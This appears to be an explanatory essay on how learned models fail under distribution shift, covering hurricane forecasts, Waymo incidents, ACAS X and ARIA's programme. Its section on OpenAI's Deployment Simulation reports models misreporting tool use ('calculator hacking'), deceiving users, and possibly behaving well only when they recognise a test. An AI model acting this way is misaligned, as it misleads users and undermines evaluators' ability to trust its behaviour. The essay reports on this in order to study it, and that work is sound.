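Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied naturally occurring shifts. For each point on a global grid and each month of the year, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They then identified every value from 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. In 2020 alone, there were about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, though a single heatwave could break records at many neighbouring points.

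Zhang and colleagues compared three leading AI models with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models were generally more accurate. For record-breaking events, the physics-based model was better at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues write that the AI models behave as if their predictions had a soft cap.

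Judging forecasts only on days when a record was broken favors a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for cases where the forecast exceeded the old record, and the physics-based model still performed better.

The training method could explain part of the result. Each AI model gives a single forecast, and training penalises the square of its error. If 30 and 40 degrees are equally likely, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is 35, so such a model will tend to underestimate extremes even when it has seen many of them. Zhang and colleagues didn't test models that forecast a range of outcomes, but they expect those models to have similar trouble with unprecedented events because they learn from the same data.

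### What the hurricane forecasts add

In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind hurricane model that produces an *ensemble* of 50 or more possible versions of the next 15 days. They fixed its design using storms from 2022, then tested it on storms from 2023 to 2025. Averaged over the ensemble, its five-day forecasts missed the storm's centre by 230 kilometres, compared with 370 kilometres for the leading physics-based ensemble. It also predicted wind speed better than a specialised American hurricane model.

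The model has also done well in live use. According to the Insurance Institute's *The hurricane AI saw coming* (2026), the US National Hurricane Center found that in 2025 the model slightly outperformed the center's official track forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead. It matched the official intensity forecasts across three Category 5 storms. In September 2026, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that the model was again beating the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. This result is more impressive because the official forecasters already use the model as guidance.

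Alet and colleagues say that their results challenge the view that machine learning performs poorly on extreme events. They are right about rare events, but their model learned from a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, including very strong ones, and the team retrained it for each test year on data up to the end of the previous year. The results therefore don't show whether the model can forecast a kind of storm missing from its training data, which is what Sun and colleagues tested. Even a storm that sets a local record may not provide such a test. Hurricane Melissa in 2025 was the strongest storm ever to hit Jamaica, according to Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), but other places had already had Category 5 storms.

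Track forecasts are also a weak test of this point because large-scale winds mostly determine where a hurricane goes, and those winds aren't rare. The FourCastNet models trained without strong storms still tracked the strongest ones about as well as the other models did. Learned models can do worse when the path itself is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, one of the models in the records study, predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024 but did worse than them on the rare typhoons that turned suddenly.

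The hurricane model's intensity forecasts are more relevant, and they show how much the choice of data matters. Developers usually train these models on global weather data that divide the world into squares about 28 kilometres wide, which are too large to record a hurricane's peak winds. Models trained only on such data predict hurricanes that are too weak. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found this in a general weather model from DeepMind (*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, 2026). It forecast location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, but its peak winds were too low. The hurricane model avoids much of this error because it also learned from the cyclone database, in which experts had recorded the actual winds. That database takes up about 10 megabytes, while the global weather data take up about 20 terabytes, two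 million times as much.

The general model had still learned something about the structure of hurricanes. Chalumeau and colleagues found that its forecasts reproduced the link between stronger winds and lower pressure almost as closely as the reference data did. By contrast, Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts violated a basic balance between wind and pressure within about 200 kilometres of a storm's centre. The violation was about as bad in the models trained on strong storms as in those trained without them, so it doesn't explain why only the models trained without strong storms failed.

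### Why models can agree and still be wrong

A model that becomes inaccurate can still be safe to use if it gives a warning. The usual way to get one is to train several models from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. The training data lead the models to similar predictions in familiar conditions, but the models may extrapolate differently in unfamiliar ones. Wide disagreement is therefore a sign that none of them is reliable.

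The difficulty is that models trained on the same data can share an error. Suppose each of *M* models makes a prediction equal to the truth plus a shared error *b* and an individual error, and that the individual errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ². The expected squared error of the models' average prediction is

*b*² + σ²/*M*.

The disagreement between the models depends only on σ², so comparing them cannot reveal *b*. Adding more models shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged.

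For example, five models might forecast that a hurricane's pressure will fall to 982, 984, 985, 986 and 988 hectopascals. Their average is 985 and they typically differ from it by about 2, so the forecast looks reliable. If the pressure falls to 940, the average is wrong by more than 20 times that amount. The forecasts of Hurricane Lee failed in this way. The five versions trained without strong storms were all trained on the same weaker ones, and all five forecast that Lee wouldn't become a Category 5 hurricane.

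Models from different laboratories can share errors too. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models in their study tended to fail on the same record-breaking events, and suggest that biases from the models' common training data may be the cause.

Forecasters check an ensemble's estimate of uncertainty by comparing its *spread*, the typical difference between its members and their average, with the error of that average. A ratio of spread to error close to 1 suggests that the estimate is about right. The hurricane model's ratio for tracks is close to 1 at most forecast lengths. Its spread for intensity is slightly too small, but much better than that of the other ensembles compared.

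This ratio is averaged over many forecasts, so a rare failure may barely change it. Suppose an ensemble has a spread of 100 kilometres in each of 1,000 forecasts, and its error is 100 kilometres in 999 of them but 1,000 kilometres in the last. The root-mean-square error is about 105 kilometres, which gives a ratio of 0.95. A reader would conclude that the ensemble was well calibrated, although its spread gave no warning of the one large error.

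Chalumeau and colleagues checked the calibration of two AI models in more detail, using storms from 2025. If an ensemble of 49 forecasts is well calibrated, the true wind speed at any place should exceed all 49 about 2 percent of the time and fall below all 49 equally often. For both AI models, the true speed fell outside the ensemble's range too often, especially above it. The physics-based ensemble's forecasts were instead too spread out at short and medium lead times.

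Comparing different kinds of model gives a better warning of errors, because the models are less likely to share them. Alet and colleagues found that physics-based models' errors were often more correlated with one another than with those of their AI model. Adding the AI model to the average of several models that forecasters use as guidance reduced track errors by 28 percent and intensity errors by 6 percent on average. At longer range, the existing average still predicted intensity better than the AI model alone.

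Someone still has to decide which model to believe when they disagree. Before a blizzard in New York in February 2026, one traditional American model consistently predicted a major storm, while AI systems gave less certain forecasts. According to Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026), many forecasters held back because no other model agreed with the traditional one and its record was mixed, but it was right. One storm is weak evidence about which kind of model is better, but it does show that disagreement between models is useful only if people have a cautious action ready.

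### Safety filters inside a learned model

Roboticists have proposed using learned models to prevent harms that are hard to write as equations, such as spilling a drink. A *learned safety filter* works like the shields and fallback controllers described earlier, except that its predictions come from a learned model. If the model predicts that an action would make a spill unavoidable, the filter substitutes a safer action.

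In unfamiliar conditions, the filter may wrongly predict that a dangerous action is safe. For example, a model trained on half-full cups may predict that a fast turn is harmless when the robot is carrying a full one. One remedy is to train several models and treat strong disagreement between their predictions as a danger in itself. The filter then avoids both actions it predicts will be harmful and actions whose results it can't predict.

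The designer has to choose how much disagreement among the models should block an action. If the threshold is set so that only 5 percent of actions exceed it in familiar conditions, a robot that takes 1,000 actions an hour would have about 50 blocked unnecessarily. A higher threshold would block fewer actions but miss more unfamiliar situations. The filter can also miss the full cup if every model learned from half-full ones and makes the same mistake.

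The filter also needs a safe alternative whose outcome it can predict. If the whole situation is unfamiliar, the models' predictions may differ widely for every action, including stopping, and the filter has no basis for choosing an action. Designers can deal with this by giving the robot a fallback whose safety doesn't depend on the learned model.

### From accurate predictions to safe decisions

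Most experiments on learned models measure the accuracy of their predictions, but people need to know whether decisions based on those predictions are safe. The survey of learned world models by Wang and colleagues, which draws on 163 works, separates four levels of evidence. A study may measure a model's predictions, the plans chosen with its help, what happens when a system carries out those plans, or how well people can keep the system safe as conditions and software change. Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at the next.

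One study in the survey found that a model's accuracy in predicting the next step needn't correlate with the performance of a system that uses it. An error matters for safety when it changes a decision, and Wang and colleagues call such an error *decision-critical*. A 50-kilometre error in a hurricane's forecast position may make no difference while the storm is far from land, but near the coast it could leave a city without an evacuation order. Whether an error is decision-critical depends on the available plans as well as on the model.

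Wang and colleagues are also cautious about estimates of uncertainty. Some experiments have found that a model's confidence estimates are wrong often enough to harm its planning, and the estimates can get worse under distribution shift. Even good calibration on average isn't enough, because planners favour the plans that a model rates too optimistically. Wang and colleagues find that existing work doesn't establish whether models are well calibrated on rare hazards, and that few studies follow an error from a prediction to its consequences.

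Alet and colleagues also estimated how useful their hurricane forecasts would be for decisions. Suppose protecting a site costs $1,000 and prevents a loss of $1 million. The owner should act whenever the chance of damaging winds is above one in 1,000. An ensemble of 50 forecasts can't estimate such a small chance well, because if just one of them predicts damaging winds, the estimate is already 2 percent. For decisions with this ratio of cost to loss, the team found that 1,000 forecasts made seven days ahead were more useful than 50 made five days ahead. Their model was also more useful than the physics-based ensemble at every ratio they tried. These are calculations about past storms, though, and don't show what people did with the forecasts.

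Even committed supporters of learning from data accept that rare failures are a problem. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that the diversity of training data determines how far a model can generalise, but it also says that the most important events may never appear in a fixed training set. It calls for models that adapt to local conditions in real time. The yearly retraining of the hurricane model is a slow form of this adaptation, and it can help with a new kind of storm only after one has occurred.

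### A test that would settle the question

The experiments so far don't settle how well learned models perform outside their training data. Supporters can argue that FourCastNet is old and that newer systems would do better, but critics can reply that the newer systems have only forecast kinds of storm that were in their training data. A fair test would have to measure how often a system fails under shifts chosen in advance, and whether its own warnings caught the failures.

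An independent group would choose what to leave out of the training data, such as all storms above a certain strength, and would keep the test cases secret. Before the test, the developers would freeze the model, the rule for issuing warnings and the fallback. The system would then make both predictions and decisions, and the group would sort each case into one of four outcomes.

| | The system gives a warning | The system gives no warning |
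|---|---|---|
| Its decision would have been safe | False alarm | Correct operation |
| Its decision would have been unsafe | Caught failure, if the fallback can act in time | Silent failure |

The rate of silent failures matters most for a safety guarantee. A test also has to count false alarms, because a system that always gave a warning would never fail silently but would be useless. The test therefore needs plenty of ordinary cases. Chalumeau and colleagues selected storms that they knew had formed, so their study couldn't measure how often the models predicted storms that never formed.

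The small number of independent storms would limit what the test could prove. Sun and colleagues made 5,100 forecasts with each group of models, but of only 20 storms. Even if a new model forecast all 20 without a silent failure, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails silently on fewer than about 14 percent of such storms. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 storms without a silent failure. An average year has five to seven Category 5 storms, so collecting that many would take more than 400 years.

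Physics-based simulators could supply the missing storms, and Sun and colleagues suggest adding simulated storms to the training data as well. The test would then show how well the learned model performs on simulated storms. To apply the result to real storms, someone would have to show that the simulator accurately simulates storms nobody has observed.

A few dozen cases could still be enough to reveal a silent failure rate well above the stated limit. Rejecting a poor warning system with this test is therefore much easier than certifying a good one for very rare disasters. For less extreme shifts, such as new roads for a driverless car or new objects for a robot, developers could collect thousands of independent cases, and the test could support a useful guarantee for those conditions.

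## What deployed systems and safety programmes have shown

Researchers who withhold strong storms from a model's training data choose the shift that the model will face. Systems in public use face shifts that nobody chose, so their history is another kind of evidence, though it is easy to read too much into that history. A low crash rate in the past is not a guarantee about future driving. A sponsor may also move money from one line of research to another for reasons unrelated to whether the research works.

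### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis have the best-documented record of any system that relies heavily on learning from data. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
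|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures (about 3, 183 and 80), with the human rates taken as exact. Chance alone can't explain differences this large. The figure for serious injuries is the least certain, because a few more crashes would change it noticeably.

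The human rates come from police reports and mileage statistics for passenger vehicles in the same counties. They exclude freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate because roughly 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. The other two rows have no such correction.

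Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers is 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles. Much of the variation between cities comes from differences in the human rate, which ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

The human group also includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones, so the comparison estimates the effect of replacing average driving with Waymo's cars. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to meet. Waymo says it can't easily compare its cars with them because nobody records how many miles they drive. It does cite a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars built between 2018 and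 2021.

Two other studies support the broad result. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed analysis of Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles, found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95 percent interval from 87 to 99 percent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, so it doesn't rely on companies' mileage figures but can't produce a crash rate.

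The advantage is smaller in rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars were in 88 that caused injuries, where human drivers would have had about 169. Those 88 make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so the data don't show how many its cars caused.

Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether to release new software, and uses these crash figures only afterwards, to check whether that process worked. The figures pool all the software versions that have driven without a human driver, so they describe an average of past versions. They include hardly any driving in snow. Waymo also says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately, although its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths.

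### Blackouts, floods and roadworks

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped abruptly at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

The cars did have a rule to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent requests for a person at a remote centre to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the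 number of disabled lights.

A backlog like this can arise even if every car behaves as its designers intended. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car requests help once every ten hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. One person can handle the 100 requests an hour. If a blackout makes every car request help once every ten minutes, there are 6,000 requests an hour, and the company needs 50 people. Tests of single cars wouldn't reveal the shortage. Stanford CIS noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were also blocking one another, and suggested that treating each car as independent could make such a jam hard to clear.

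The blackout also exposed a weakness in the usual fallback of stopping. A stationary car is much less likely to injure someone than a moving one, but a car that stops in an intersection can hold up an ambulance. Waymo's crash comparison includes collisions with stopped taxis, but not the delays those taxis cause.

Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. Other unusual conditions caused trouble in 2026. After gridlock involving Waymo's cars on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California for rules on how driverless cars should operate during emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city again during a storm, because several cars couldn't get through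 flooded streets and were causing traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

That same week, California ordered Waymo's cars off its freeways as an "imminent hazard". The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo's crash comparison couldn't have shown whether the cars were safe on freeways, because it covers only surface streets. The company had driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison.

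The crash record remains valid despite these events. Human drivers also get stuck in floods and hesitate at dark traffic lights, although they don't all rely on the same remote centre. But the events are a reason not to infer from a low average crash rate that the vehicles will cope with conditions that were rare or absent in the data behind that average.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains the cause unusually clearly.

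Waymo had programmed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. This caused no known problems at school buses until a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way.

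The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo detected the first known case on 22 September. By mid-November its cars had received 12 traffic citations for this behaviour. The fault caused no collisions, and Waymo replaced the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

Waymo's earlier mileage gave little assurance against this fault. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, as NHTSA noted when it opened its first investigation, but the faulty release didn't exist yet. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about repairs also applies to improvements, since changing one part of a program can make a previously harmless part dangerous. The crash comparison couldn't have revealed the fault either, because there were no crashes. The fleet drove about two million miles a week, so 12 citations in seven weeks is fewer than one per million miles.

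The problem also continued after the repair. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said it was fully installed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

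At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a query to its remote centre about whether this was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, says that a person in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car got help from a mentor, as in the theory of Plaut and colleagues, but the mentor's answer was wrong.

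Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, though schools were on holiday for part of that time.

### Forecasting how a language model will misbehave

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses records of real conversations to forecast how often a new language model will misbehave. The method, called Deployment Simulation, takes a random sample of conversations with an existing model, removes the last reply from each, and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the new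 model's release, the team checks the forecast by grading real conversations in the same way.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although those forecasts included a software correction made after the model's release. For earlier models, they compared forecasts with real rates in retrospect.

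OpenAI's headline figure of 92 percent is how often simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of some kind of forbidden content would rise or fall from one model to the next. It covers 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation was right in 12 of them, and OpenAI's existing test, a collection of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, was right in seven. Including misaligned actions, such as deceiving users, lowers the figure for simulation to 84 percent.

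The 92 percent figure comes from only 13 cases, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 64 to nearly 100 percent. It also does not measure whether a model is safe enough, since a developer could predict every direction correctly and still release a model that misbehaves too often.

Forecasts of the rates themselves are more useful for that decision. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), they were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or 7. The team had also planned to compare simulation with the simplest possible forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. On the main measure for that comparison, simulation did no better overall. Many of the rates had hardly changed, but where they had changed by at least half, simulation was more accurate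 for eight of 11 kinds of misbehaviour.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated the rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team expected this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues say errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the forecasting method in its current form.

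They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. To separate these differences from changes in what users asked, they replayed GPT-5.4 on users' conversations with GPT-5.2 and on users' conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is a good result for distribution shift, but the models were released within months of each other and people used them in similar ways.

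A harder test used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these older conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. WildChat's users also differ from today's in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time.

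Neither test covers users who change their behaviour because the new model can do something its predecessor couldn't. If a model gains access to bank accounts, the old conversations contain no requests to move money. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence of robustness to such jumps in capability. The method also replaces only one reply, so it misses how people adapt to the new model over a longer conversation.

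OpenAI also says that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, each kind of failure could occur up to 500 times a day without being detected. OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing and other targeted checks for these rare failures.

One advantage of simulated deployments over artificial tests is that models seem less likely to recognise them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from real use or from a test, it classed about 5 percent of both the real and the simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of the traditional test cases. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore have much less chance to do so in a simulated deployment.

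Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they use tools that change the world outside the conversation. An unreleased agent with live tools could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so the team had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When this simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier responses, a separate model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones was wrong 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

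Test designers can also be wrong about whether a test is isolated from real systems. Anthropic's designers made this mistake in cybersecurity tests where an open internet connection let models act on real systems.

Researchers have begun to ask what role such evidence should play in safety cases for advanced AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie each safety case to a specific deployment context. A forecast from Deployment Simulation could support the claim about common misbehaviour in such a case, but the developer would still have to argue that the context will stay the same and that rare failures are tolerable.

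### What the ACAS X model achieved

Most of the safety argument for ACAS X, the collision-avoidance software for airliners, rests on models that people wrote. Its developers produced the table of advisories using a probabilistic model in which aircraft accelerate partly at random. They assigned a large penalty to a near-collision and smaller ones to alarms and changes of advice, then calculated which advisory had the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The resulting system accepts some risk, because one that accepted none would sound so many alarms that pilots might start ignoring them.

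Jeannin and colleagues checked the table with a second model, which had no probabilities and covered every course the pilot could fly while following the advisory. They found a better advisory at 2.3 percent of grid points. This is not the share of encounters affected, because the count weights all grid points equally, including combinations of position and speed that aircraft almost never reach. Engineers can still examine each point as a precise case, and one such point exposed the fault in horizontal timing.

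A proof of this kind can also remain valid after some changes that would make test results out of date. If an airport becomes busier, aircraft meet more often and in different ways, so the estimate of how many collisions ACAS Xa prevents may no longer hold. A proof that a particular advisory keeps two aircraft apart from a particular starting position would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how often aircraft start there. Keeping them apart still depends on the pilot complying in time, which no proof about the software can ensure.

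ACAS Xa has a much more limited service record than Waymo, and collisions between airliners are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence that the system prevents them. The case for the hand-written models therefore depends on what they contributed during development.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The most ambitious attempt to extend such guarantees to advanced AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, led it until Nora Ammann succeeded him. Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in business and in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that checks an AI system's proposals before anyone acts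 on them.

The plan included £18 million from ARIA for a non-profit to develop the machine learning the plan needed, but ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year was more capable than he had expected. He thought many of the abilities the programme had intended to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

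In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. First, AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million into mathematical and software tools for modelling and verification. Second, timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. Neither reason is a finding that world models fail. ARIA said in 2025 that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged.

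*Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's public description of the programme, expands on the second reason. The original applications were meant to show a way of providing AI that would be much less risky than an open-ended chat service. That would reduce the danger only if developers held back their riskiest systems, and ARIA now believes they won't. A guarantee on one company's system, however good its world model, doesn't protect anyone from another company's system that has no guarantee.

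The programme's applications now start with cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. Ammann's thesis cites the growing urgency as AI gets better at attacking software, and an encouraging precedent. In its HACMS project, the American defence research agency DARPA built real systems, including a crewed helicopter, using formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

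HACMS is probably the best evidence in this field that a proof can hold up outside the laboratory. The testers' failure to break in is also a track record, and other attackers might have succeeded. The result concerns software, whose designers decide which inputs it accepts and what it does with them. Ammann acknowledges that the effort of proving such software correct has grown steeply with its size, a problem she expects AI to solve.

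Physical systems remain in the programme's scope. Its thesis describes a move from software to embedded systems, then to energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices as the tools improve. For automated control, it describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate covering their combined behaviour. But ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, while letting the existing projects finish. In May 2026 it still had some applications funding to allocate and was considering another funding call in 2027, the year the programme ends.

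The physical projects haven't yet shown whether the approach works. ARIA gives the most detail on SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. These are sensible first steps, but none tests a guarantee against a real delay or shortage. The programme also aims to balance energy grids and design clinical trials, but ARIA's description gives no results for either.

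In her thesis, Ammann is also cautious about epidemics, the climate and the wider economy, where critics find world models least convincing. She writes that causes in these areas are uncertain and evidence comes in many forms, and suggests that verification there may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model is useful because scientists can see its assumptions and whether its parts contradict one another. But it can't support the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues described, because a model of an epidemic can be consistent and still be wrong about how many people will die.
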